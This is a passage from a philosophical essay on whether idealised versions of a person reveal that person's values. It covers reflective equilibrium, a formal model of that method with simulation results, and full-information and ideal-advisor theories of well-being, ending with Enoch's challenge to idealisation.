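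This helps people discover that they were wrong, but it also makes their eventual values harder to predict. Someone who changes their mind about personal identity may come to care less about their own distant future, even though nobody has raised a moral objection to caring about it. They have corrected a mistake if the old concern rested on their old theory of identity, as Alfred's concern for Doggo rested on the belief that Doggo was conscious, but otherwise they have lost a value.

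### How much weight the starting point keeps

Philosophers who accept wide equilibrium still disagree about whether initial judgments should have any advantage over later ones. Catherine Elgin holds that initial commitments have a weak presumption in their favour and "are not to be given up without reason". She thinks coherence alone isn't enough, because a set of beliefs can fit together simply by leaving out whatever would conflict with it. Michael DePaul gives initial judgments no priority. On his view, a person who reads Marx or Nietzsche may undergo a conversion, reject much of what they used to believe, and still be following the method correctly.

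Elgin's and DePaul's positions are closer than they seem. Elgin allows considerations that had no initial standing to displace ones that did, and DePaul's converts presumably have reasons for converting. Rawls wrote that a person's sense of justice may or may not undergo a radical shift. The remaining disagreement is about close calls, where Elgin would have the person keep the old view.

Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, try to specify how a person's new view must be tied to their starting point. They set no minimum share of commitments that the person must keep, but the person must be able to explain why they gave up the ones they did, in a way that makes it plausible that the new view is still about the same subject. If a theory implied that hurting people for fun is right, for instance, we would conclude that it isn't a theory of morality.

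This condition guards against changing the subject, but it doesn't prevent a person's values from changing. A convert to Nietzsche who has stopped valuing compassion is still talking about how to live, and may explain the change very well. Baumberger and Brun also accept explanations that have little to do with the abandoned commitment itself. For example, a person may give up a few commitments because doing so makes the theory simpler or more precise. They describe equilibrium as a balance between the "conservative" pull of the person's commitments and the "progressive" pull of goals like simplicity and precision.

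Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one scientific theory to another, but a stranger reason to stop valuing something. If a woman's love of her home town fits none of her principles, she may reasonably conclude that her principles don't cover everything she cares about. A defender of reflective equilibrium could reply that a poor fit is sometimes a sign of error, and should trouble her if, for example, she thinks every child's suffering matters equally but is unmoved by suffering abroad. I think it should trouble her because she already accepts the principle, not because the resulting theory would be simpler.

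Conversion raises a different difficulty. A person may ratify each step, accepting each change on seeing the reasons for it, but their starting self might refuse to ratify the end result, because some of the later reasons persuade only someone who has already accepted the earlier changes. In DePaul's version, the starting self's only connection with the outcome is sometimes that it approves of the method, which is what the standard of authorisation requires.

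### A formal model

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium leave it vague how strongly the starting point should count. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. A topic consists of N sentences and their negations, together with the entailments among them. The agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles taken from the same sentences. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory with an achievement function. With the default weights it is:

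achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

All three components have a maximum of 1:

- account = 1 − (a/N)². To find a, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory entails but the agent hasn't accepted.
- systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences the theory entails, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle therefore gets full marks, and an empty theory gets zero.
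- faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

Faithfulness, as this formula defines it, captures less than whether an answer still expresses the person's endorsed values. It counts how many of the starting sentences are kept and gives them equal weight. Denying a former conviction reduces faithfulness no more than ceasing to have a view about it.

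The agent chooses the theory that scores best with their initial commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. It can end below the highest possible score, because the agent never changes theory and commitments in the same step. They call a state a "full" equilibrium if it has the highest possible score and its theory entails all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. In 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended at the highest possible score, and about three quarters of those were full equilibria.

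One of their examples shows the effect of the weight on faithfulness. It uses seven abstract symbols, which we can interpret as moral judgments and principles. Suppose the agent begins with five judgments. Four are about helping people, and all four follow from the principle that one should help those in greatest need. The fifth is that one should keep a promise to a friend who has since died, which the principle neither entails nor contradicts. A rival principle, that one should always keep one's word, would support the fifth judgment but contradict two of the others.

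The agent can adopt the principle about need and drop the promise, keep the promise as a commitment that no principle explains, or make it a second principle. In each case they also accept whatever the principle about need entails, including the rejection of its rival. The table compares the scores under the default weights with the scores under weights that favour faithfulness more. The second set raises faithfulness to 0.46 and reduces the others in proportion, to 0.21 for account and 0.33 for systematicity.

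| What happens to the promise | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with faithfulness at 0.10 | Score with faithfulness at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1 | 1 | 48/49 | **0.998** | 0.991 |
| Kept without a principle | 48/49 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | **0.996** |
| Kept as a second principle | 1 | 48/49 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.993 |

Each of these states falls short of a perfect score by 1/49 of one weight, and no other state scores higher than the best of them. Under the default weights, faithfulness has the smallest weight, so the agent drops the promise. If the weight on faithfulness rises above 0.28 and the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other, the agent keeps the promise. The result is then no longer a full equilibrium, because the theory doesn't account for everything the agent accepts.

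Under the default weights, the agent gives up the promise without ever meeting an argument against keeping promises to the dead. They first adopt it as a principle alongside the one about need, then remove it from the theory because the theory scores better with one principle. Since no principle now supports the promise, they drop it as a commitment too.

If faithfulness had zero weight, any one-principle theory would get a perfect score of 1 as long as the agent accepted exactly what it entailed. The agent could adopt the rival principle, deny two of the five starting judgments, drop a third, and still get that score. The starting point would affect where the agent began to search but not which end states counted as best.

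Beisbart and colleagues consider the results plausible and note that the agent typically drops initial commitments that are poorly connected to the rest. Dropping them may well be right if the aim is a justified theory. But isolation is weak evidence against a commitment when the aim is to find out what someone values, since attachments to particular people and places often follow from no principle. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more committed to some things than to others, and that the model could include this. The agent might then keep the promise if it mattered enough to them.

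Somebody also has to choose the weights. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the method itself might fix them, that they might depend on the topic, or that each person might set their own. The last option would bring the result closer to the person's own values, because people differ in how much disorder they will tolerate to keep a conviction. But each person would then have to settle something important about their values before the method could help them. Whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as Richard Brandt and others have complained, also depends on the weights.

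### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

If everyone who reflected well ended up with the same values, it would matter less that the method can take people far from their starting point, since they could at least regard those values as correct. Freivogel examined whether this happens by simulating the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences, with two random starting points per topic. The simulations gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The analysis counted only full equilibria, which agents reached from about half of the starting points.

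Among the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to exactly one. The other 23% led to more than one, even with the same initial commitments, topic and weights. The results varied only because the agent chose at random when two options scored equally well. This is a simple form of path dependence. When two agents with different starting points on the same topic each had a single full equilibrium, they reached the same one in 27% of cases.

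Reflection brought agents closer together overall. Only 7% of pairs could have combined their initial commitments without contradiction, but 31% could have combined their final ones. However, about a sixth of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

A further set of simulations tried every possible starting point on each of 30 topics. Typically, about 870 starting points on a topic led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. This answers critics who suspect that the method merely returns whatever people put in. Yet on every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another, so reflection could lead a person to any single claim or to its negation, depending on where they started.

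In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, which guarantees each member of a community reaches an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how members deliberate.

Freivogel's simulated worlds are tiny and artificial, and the agents can't argue with one another as real people do, which might produce more agreement. On the other hand, real topics involve far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties, and real people can't survey every possible theory before choosing one. In related simulations, agents who could change their view of only one sentence at a time were less likely to end at the highest possible score. People also lack the model's guarantee that reflection will end, because the proof depends on a fixed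 list of sentences and a person can always encounter a new argument.

### Justifying a view and revealing one

Philosophers claim both that a person who reaches reflective equilibrium is justified in holding the resulting view and that this view shows what the person valued all along. The two claims are easy to confuse. Rawls encouraged both. He presented the method as a way of justifying principles of justice, but he also wrote that a person's principles characterise their moral sensibility, and that the method "is, if you wish, a kind of psychology".

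Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a man's judgments about whom to help all fit the principle that people who resemble him come first. He has never put this principle into words, and he is appalled when he recognises it. The principle accurately described his judgments but did nothing to justify them. Rawls called moral philosophy Socratic because we may want to change our considered judgments once we see the principles behind them, even if those principles fit perfectly.

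Suppose the man then begins to treat strangers as equals. His new view may be much better justified than the old one, but whether it also reveals something he already valued depends on where his horror came from. If he had always believed in fairness and never noticed that he was violating it, the new view expresses a value he had from the start. If he came to believe in fairness during his reflection, perhaps from a book, he has improved his values rather than discovered what they already were.

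Daniels, in an earlier encyclopedia entry also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the end point as a set of views that we are not inclined to revise further, because together they are the most credible to us. This describes well what it is to endorse values at the end of reflection, but it leaves out what the person endorsed at the beginning.

François Schroeter proposed a more modest exercise that is better suited to revealing values. He compares it with the way Socrates drew out his pupils' half-formed ideas. People put their vague moral notions into precise words and see whether they still accept them. They may revise some of these notions, but they needn't build a theory or settle on a final view. They wouldn't have to give up a promise to a dead friend just because they had no principle to support it.

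### Objections to the method

Brandt's main objection was that coherence can't make unfounded beliefs credible. People are more confident of some initial moral judgments than others, but he saw no reason to think that the confident ones are more likely to be correct, and a consistent set of them might be no more than consistent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened the objection with the example of a person who starts from the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. If this person is calm, sincere and sure of it, the standard method allows the judgment as a starting point, and the person may still hold it at the end.

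T. M. Scanlon replies that justification comes from the process of identifying our judgments, learning more about them and perhaps modifying them in the light of principles. He adds that we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that they are justified in believing the result. We can look for where their reasoning departed from ours and ask who decided better there. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but he concedes a good deal to Brandt by adopting it, because reaching equilibrium no longer guarantees that a view is justified.

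The objection is much weaker against the claim that equilibrium reveals what people value. The random killer's equilibrium could be an excellent account of appalling values. Someone who wants to know what the killer endorses has no reason to correct the starting judgments, and correcting them would make the answer less faithful.

David Copp objected that people's considered judgments can change even when the facts don't, so the standard they use to justify their principles drifts over time. D. W. Haslett argued that even at a single time there may be several ways of fitting a person's judgments and principles together. Rawls had already conceded most of this. He allowed that a person might have no unique equilibrium, and that their initial judgments or the course of their reflection might affect where they end up, but he didn't try to resolve the matter.

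Carl Knight replied in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) that moral facts can be fixed even if a person's equilibrium drifts. The method's defenders claimed only that a belief becomes better justified when it fits with the rest of what a person thinks after reflection, not that the method tracks the truth perfectly. Two people can hold conflicting beliefs that are both well justified, as scientists sometimes do, and so can one person at different times.

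That seems a fair defence of the claim about justification, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular person really values. Suppose a woman's equilibrium ranks loyalty above fairness only because of the order in which she read the arguments. Then she had no ranking to begin with, like the philosopher whose view of the trolley cases depends on their order. She could check for this by going back over the arguments in a different order. If she reached the same ranking each time, she would have better reason to think it expresses something she brought to the reflection. Otherwise, she could claim as already her own at most what the different equilibria have in common.

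Peter Singer and Joseph Raz suspect that the wide version of the method is empty. Singer objected to reflective equilibrium by arguing that our reluctance to push a man off a footbridge is an evolved emotional response to the sort of violence our ancestors could commit, and that we should give it no weight. Defenders answered that a person can add Singer's argument to their background theories and revise the judgment accordingly. Singer thought that a method able to absorb any criticism like this was "close to vacuous", and Raz concluded that it just returns us to ordinary philosophical argument.

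Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method does exclude something, because it forbids us to decide in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, or that another class should not count. For example, it rules out the view that only general principles, and not judgments about cases, can be evidence in ethics. Scanlon's answer is hard to reconcile with Rawls's own practice of leaving out hesitant judgments at the start, which Scanlon regards as at most a practical compromise.

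An almost empty method can still be a good way to decide what to think, just as "consider all the arguments" is good advice. But it gives much less support to the claim that the resulting values are still the person's own. If someone would hold a value in wide reflective equilibrium, they would hold it after considering everything relevant, however much they changed in the process. Any limit on that change has to be added to the method, for example through Elgin's presumption in favour of initial commitments or a weight like the one on faithfulness in the formal model.

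## What a fully informed version of a person would want

Some philosophers instead improve only what the person knows and how clearly the person can picture it, then let the person's desires change in response. This looks like a promising way to keep an idealised answer faithful to the person, because information seems to be the one improvement that people have no reason to resist. Alfred, for example, lost none of his ends by learning that Doggo was a robot.

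Most of these philosophers wanted to define what is good for a person, not describe what the person values. Sobel traces the project to John Stuart Mill, who held that one option is better for someone than another if, moral considerations aside, they would prefer it when fully acquainted with both. Later writers had to explain what full acquaintance involves and whether a person who had it would still be a good guide to what the original person needs.

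### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire. One difficulty is that a man may long for champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so foreseeing them doesn't weaken his desire enough. People also sometimes get what they wanted and find it disappointing. Sidgwick therefore counts a result as desirable to the degree that the person would desire it if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like. The person must also suppose that they could attain it, because prudent people suppress desires for things they can't attain, such as perfect health or great wealth, without thinking these things any less good.

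A result may be everything the person imagined and still have terrible consequences, so Sidgwick needed a separate account of a person's good on the whole. He didn't think a lack of later regret was enough, because some conduct changes what people desire. Someone might live and die as a "contented pig" when they could have been something better. His solution is to have the person compare the alternatives from where they stand now:

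Something is part of a person's good on the whole if and only if they would now desire it, all things considered, if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to them.

This definition idealises the person's knowledge and imagination but doesn't make their desires coherent. The word "now" helps keep the answer faithful to the person's own values, because it makes the pig's future contentment only a fact for the present person to consider, and they may find it revolting.

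Sidgwick admitted that it was somewhat paradoxical to claim that people commonly mean anything so elaborate by their good. He preferred to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. But the more elaborate definition relies only on facts about what people do or would desire, not on any judgement about what they ought to desire, and later philosophers wanted to keep that advantage.

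### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Sidgwick didn't explain how anyone would acquire such a forecast. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a procedure that he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront people with facts and logic. The person calls the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence them through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced states such as relaxation, since any of these could bring in someone else's values. Brandt's definition is then:

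A person's desire for something for its own sake is rational if and only if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or result from it.

Brandt proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. His procedure idealises how vividly a person considers information more than how much they know, because it uses only the information available. It also bans outside influence, which is a sensible precaution if the result is meant to be the person's own.

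Some desires would survive any amount of information. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing would extinguish them, and by his definition these count as rational. Sennett objects that the same is true of the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family. Sennett suggests it might be better to call a desire rational only if facts and logic would create or strengthen it, and to call desires that they leave untouched neither rational nor irrational.

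Frankfurt's unwilling addict could know everything about the drug, picture it all vividly, and still crave it while disowning the craving. So even if a desire survives full exposure to the facts, that is poor evidence that the person endorses it.

### From the informed self to the ideal advisor

Suppose a woman wants to take a test to find out whether she carries the gene for a serious illness. A fully informed version of her would not want to take the test, but only because it would already know the result. If what is good for her were whatever that version wanted for itself, taking the test would do her no good, even though she could use the result to plan her life.

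Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone tries to define a fact about the actual situation by what would be true in a different one, but overlooks that the change in situation alters that fact. Frankfurt's physician could make a similar mistake by treating the desire he would have as an addict as a guide to what he wants as a doctor.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the fallacy by asking the informed self a different question. He calls the actual person A and the improved version A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances, and perfect judgement about how to achieve given ends. Railton wants to know what A+ would want for A, not what A+ would want for A+, which makes A+ an ideal advisor:

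Something is good for a person if and only if a fully informed version of that person, imagining being in the person's actual condition and circumstances, would want the actual person to want or seek it.

A+ has nothing left to learn but can still want the woman to take her test. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would soon help, so he wants Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. Another traveller in the same condition, Tad, wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Railton thinks we can explain the difference between the two by the fact that Tad's wants matched his interests.

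Strictly, Railton thinks that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink them. Those facts also explain why a fully informed Lonnie would give this advice. A doctor who knows them can therefore recommend water without first working out what a fully informed Lonnie would think.

Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action. *Swimming Upstream*, a paper critical of his view, presents it as an equivalence:

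A has reason to do something if and only if A's fully rational self would want A to do it.

Smith's fully rational self knows all the relevant facts and has made its desires coherent by bringing them into reflective equilibrium. He held that there are moral reasons only if the desires of fully rational people would converge. If they did, everyone's idealised answer to a moral question would be the same, so it would no longer reflect one person's values more than another's. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) rejects his earlier explanation of how reason can criticise desires for things people want for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

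Smith also argued that people have reason to do what their rational self would advise, rather than what that self would do. His example was Watson's defeated squash player. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he went over, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replied that philosophers who prefer the example model can easily accommodate such cases. He added that if Smith's model connects reasons with advice, it no longer connects them with motivation, since people can be unmoved by good advice. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, disagrees, arguing that the advisor is too involved in the actual person's psychology to recommend anything unconnected to what motivates that person. Whether she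 is right depends on how the advisor decides what to recommend.

### Why the advisor needs goodwill

The move from example to advice introduced a new problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares the advisor with a man called John who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish is about what his neighbour does, but it serves John's own goals and doesn't show what would be good for the neighbour. An informed self may also have different goals from the actual person. If it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person, we would think it perverse and wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for the person.

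The natural solution is to require that the advisor be benevolent. But Shemmer points out that being benevolent means trying to promote someone's good, which is what Railton set out to define. This makes the definition circular, but an informed self can still be a source of advice. People ask well-informed friends for help every day and rely on their goodwill without having a definition of what is good for anyone.

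Railton noticed a related problem that does affect practical use. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside its own desires when imagining life as A. More generally, giving people the information they need to judge their interests may change those interests. He compares this to how surveys, and even reflection, can affect the preferences people express, and says we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for such interference. We can't simply subtract the interference, because we would need to know what the person's interests were without it.

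### Comparing lives from the inside

A fully informed advisor would need to know what each of the person's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the whole approach unworkable. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advisor's preferences determine what is good for a person only if the advisor can accurately compare all the lives the person might lead.
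2. Nobody can accurately assess some of these lives without experiencing them.
3. The advisor must therefore experience them one after another, and either remember each life while living the next or forget it until the end.
4. An advisor who remembers the earlier lives will not experience the later ones as the actual person would.
5. An advisor who forgets them will recover all the memories at the end, but may then be unable to appreciate what each life was like to someone who knew only that one.
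6. So no advisor can make all the comparisons that the definition requires.

For example, a young woman might be choosing between entering a convent and becoming a trader in a big city. If the advisor tries trading first and still remembers it in the convent, she will know what she has given up, as a nun who entered at eighteen would not. If she starts with the convent, she will bring its habits of mind to the trading floor. Erasing her memory after each life would solve this, but she must recover both sets of memories to judge at the end, and neither the nun nor the trader would share the outlook of someone who has been both. Sobel also feared that recovering the memories of a great many lives might drive the advisor mad.

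Critics have challenged several of these steps. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines the argument and many of the replies, partly because the same problems might affect extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide AI by what people would want if they knew more. Anton Tupa denies the second premise, arguing that an advisor could know all the truths about a life and judge it by them without adopting the outlook of the person living it. But if the emotional part of Sidgwick's forecast matters, a list of truths may leave out what made the forecast worth having.

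Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a good enough memory would let the advisor appreciate very different points of view. Gwern dismisses the fear of madness as a failure to imagine a mind without ordinary human limits. Both replies make the advisor easier to imagine but less like the person. If a mind could absorb a thousand lives without strain, it isn't obvious why its preferences should define what is good for a young woman who couldn't.

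Gwern also rejects the first premise, arguing that any moral theory can face cases that nobody could judge correctly, so rejecting a theory because its judge might sometimes err would mean rejecting every moral theory. This is a good reply if the advisor's preferences are evidence of what is good for the person. A defender of the definition can't use it, because if the advisor's preference is what makes one life better than another, the preference can't be mistaken, and any distortion in it would change what is good for the person.

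A defender can reply more modestly by treating a person's good like baldness, as a reader of Gwern's outline suggests. A philosopher can define baldness without drawing a sharp line between bald heads and the rest. Similarly, if some equally well-informed advisors prefer the convent and others prefer the city, neither life is determinately better. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for someone. With this reply, the definition doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, but if the advisors disagreed about most of the important choices, people would learn little from it about their good.

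Many comparisons don't raise these problems. Another reader imagines Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs special experience to see that Alice had the better day. Similarly, Lonnie's advisor doesn't need to have lived as a nun to give Lonnie good advice. Sobel's argument can therefore refute a definition that covers all lives without undermining most ordinary advice. It mainly undermines advice about choices that will change what the person wants.

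Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream will have the same tastes whichever they eat. But someone choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one of stubborn insensitivity to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who appreciated both would therefore have no settled character from which to prefer one to the other.

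This problem is deeper than the distorted memories Sobel describes, because even an advisor who knew every life perfectly would need a standpoint from which to choose among them. Norlin replies that Rosati never proves such an advisor impossible, only that one is very hard to imagine. That may be enough to put the burden of proof on anyone whose definition relies on the advisor, since the definition requires the advisor to have definite preferences.

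Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives an everyday example of the same difficulty. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, but if you stay single you will prefer being married. You have all the facts, but your later preferences give you no stable standard for deciding. Sidgwick would have you consult your present desires, so the answer would at least be your own.

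Sobel raised the corresponding problem about time. A person's outlook changes over the years, so their informed self at 25 may disagree with their informed self at 60. Anyone defining what is good for a whole life must either favour one of these selves arbitrarily or find a rule for combining their views. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to know what a person endorses now, since they have a reason to start from the person's present self and values.

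### Whether the actual life would look worth living

Sobel also worried that the advisor might think the actual person would be better off dead. Having had perfect knowledge and enormous mental powers, the advisor might see a return to ordinary life as we would see life after suffering severe brain damage. The judgement would then reflect how much the advisor would lose, even if the ordinary life was good for the person living it.

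Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, suggests that an unappreciative advisor might come to value ordinary lives after experiencing enough of them. That is possible, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. One could instead instruct the advisor to ignore the contrast and consider only how good each life is for the person who lives it. But that instruction, like the requirement of benevolence, relies on the notion of a life being good for someone, which the advisor's preferences were supposed to explain.

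The worry is weaker the more ordinary the advisor is. A friend who knows that Lonnie is dehydrated has no reason to pity his whole life. A much wiser advisor could still explain what is wrong with a person's life, and the person could then judge whether the complaint was about the life itself or only about how it compared with the advisor's.

### Whether the advisor speaks for the person

Rosati also argues that even if the advisor is sane and has definite preferences, the person may have no reason to care about those preferences. Her premise is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what the person cares about or could care about. To understand every option, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and those capacities may lead the advisor to care about different things. The person may then be indifferent to what the advisor wants.

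Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must feel empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and may therefore want her to stop. But the actual woman has no empathy and may not be moved, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. In a more disturbing case from Shemmer, a gay man's informed self has tried a heterosexual relationship, has come to feel disgust at homosexuality, and wants the man to start changing his desires. The man could reasonably say that this informed self isn't really him.

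Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point about David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If David already loves music, it is easy to see why his informed self would want him to go. But Zhuang doubts that the idealised David's enthusiasm gives the actual David any reason to go if he feels nothing for music now and would become a fan only after much more experience of it. Zhuang also objects that appealing to David's present love of music would make his good depend on his state of mind, when Railton wanted it to be objective. This objection seems weaker, because Railton required only that a person's good be independent of what anyone thinks it is, and he counted existing tastes among the facts that determine it.

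Some philosophers reject Rosati's premise that a person's good must be something they could care about. Sarch (2010) argues that all five of her arguments for it fail. If he is right, empathy might be good for the tactless woman even if she could never care about it. That would help Railton's definition, but the advice still wouldn't be faithful, because something she couldn't care about can hardly be among the values she now endorses.

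Beaulieu answers that people are motivated partly by their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an advisor with more empathy, just as Harriet already wanted to lose her sadistic desire. If she is proud of her bluntness, Beaulieu's reply doesn't apply to her. So the same advice could be faithful to one woman's values but not to those of another woman who behaves the same way.

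Rosati did not require the advisor to be the same person in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, she allowed that an informed standpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. This gives the actual person some control over who may advise them. Someone who wants to know how their remarks affect their friends has reason to accept an empathetic advisor on that subject, but not necessarily on their choice of career. Rosati later argued that we have fairly conclusive reasons to reject any theory that defines welfare in terms of desire.

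Shemmer argues that the advisor should recommend only desires that it would be rational for the person to adopt on learning that the advisor recommends them. It would be unreasonable for the advisor to want a desire to appear in someone's mind out of nowhere. The advisor also can't just assume that the person already has all the information, because the person would then know as much as the advisor, and the woman with the gene test would again have no reason to take it. The advisor therefore needs a justification that the person could understand, or that someone the person reasonably trusts could understand on their behalf.

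This condition excludes some advice that Railton's definition would admit. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion when the evidence permitted the conversion but didn't require it. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, but that wish alone gives the person no good reason to do so. But a warning that the glass contains petrol easily meets the condition, because the person wants to stay alive and someone could show them evidence of what is in the glass.

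Someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream might have an informed self who has tried vanilla too and prefers it. Shemmer argues that, under this condition, the advisor still can't justify recommending vanilla, because the preference doesn't follow from anything the person already wants. The advisor can't appeal to the person's desire for pleasure either, if the theory is meant to explain what pleasure and well-being are. Yet most people would say that vanilla would be good for this person, so Shemmer concludes that the only coherent version of Railton's account conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

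Shemmer's condition does better as a test of faithfulness. Someone who has never tasted vanilla doesn't yet value it, whether or not it would be good for them. If they already want to try delicious things, an advisor who isn't trying to define pleasure can appeal to that wish. The condition is close to ratification, except that someone the person trusts may grasp the reasons on the person's behalf.

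### Settling for less than full information

Many of these problems come from requiring full information. Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin proposes counting people as fully informed when they know everything they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions are close to Watson's cool and non-self-deceptive moment, and someone in them is still recognisably the same person.

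Don Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, objected that this would make people's good depend on the science of their day. Smoking, for instance, might have been good for someone until researchers linked it to cancer. This is a serious objection to a definition of a person's good, because smoking endangered the smoker's lungs all along. Advisors can still use the best available information, since they have no other kind, and can admit they were wrong when better evidence arrives.

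Railton observes that we often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to the fully informed self, A+, but Railton concedes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Order affects even professional philosophers' judgments about a pair of trolley cases, so a prediction about thousands of successive changes deserves much less confidence than a prediction about one. This limits practical approximations as well as the definition, because errors can accumulate even when each step looks reasonable.

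In his later paper, Sobel answers David Enoch's challenge to explain why anyone should idealise desires at all. He defends informed desires because they respond to what an option would really be like. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and taste each one when equally hungry, and they might vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. These steps give the person a more accurate idea of each flavour, and the testers don't need to decide in advance which one should win.

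The comparison works well for ice cream and for many other choices that leave a person's tastes unchanged. It works less well for the woman choosing between the convent and the city, because she can't return to her original tastes after trying one life and before trying the other.

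## Whether idealised answers have authority over present values

Even if someone could find out whether a fully informed version of that young woman would choose the convent or the city for her, she could still ask why that should settle the matter. People defer to experts about whether a mushroom is poisonous because the experts are more likely to be right. It is less clear why anyone should defer about what to value, especially on the subjectivist view that things are good for a person because of that person's own attitudes.

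### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch turned this into a general objection in his paper *Why Idealize?* (2005). He starts with someone who wants to know the time. It makes sense for them to check the battery in their watch, because a watch with a good battery is a better guide to something that doesn't depend on the watch. But if the reading on the watch determined what time it was, the watch would be right however weak the battery. As Sobel reports it, the argument runs roughly like this:

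1. People normally have reason to improve a procedure because the improved version will better track something independent of the procedure.
2. Subjectivists hold that a person's responses make things good for that person, so improved responses have no independent fact about the person's good to track.
3. Subjectivists therefore can't give the normal reason for improving the responses.
4. It isn't enough that improved responses give more plausible results, since a theorist could rig many different theories to do that.
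5. Subjectivism is attractive because it connects people's good with what matters to them, and this favours their actual responses.
6. So subjectivists have no good reason to rely on idealised responses instead.

Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they have a rationale but get absurd results, while idealising those desires gives better results but has no rationale.

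Subjectivists could point out that people already idealise in ordinary life. Someone unsure about moving to the country tries to picture life there in more detail, and trusts the desire that results. Enoch replied that people do this because they implicitly believe in values that exist independently of their desires. *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2024) describes the thought experiment Enoch used to support this. Imagine atheists who hold that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it was. They can't justify the ideal conditions by pointing to how believers treat prophets, because believers care about a prophet's condition only as a means of learning what God wants.

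Enoch admitted that his argument is much weaker against philosophers who openly propose to replace ordinary thinking about value with something better. Sobel says that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit, so this is a large concession.

### Wanting a thing as it really is

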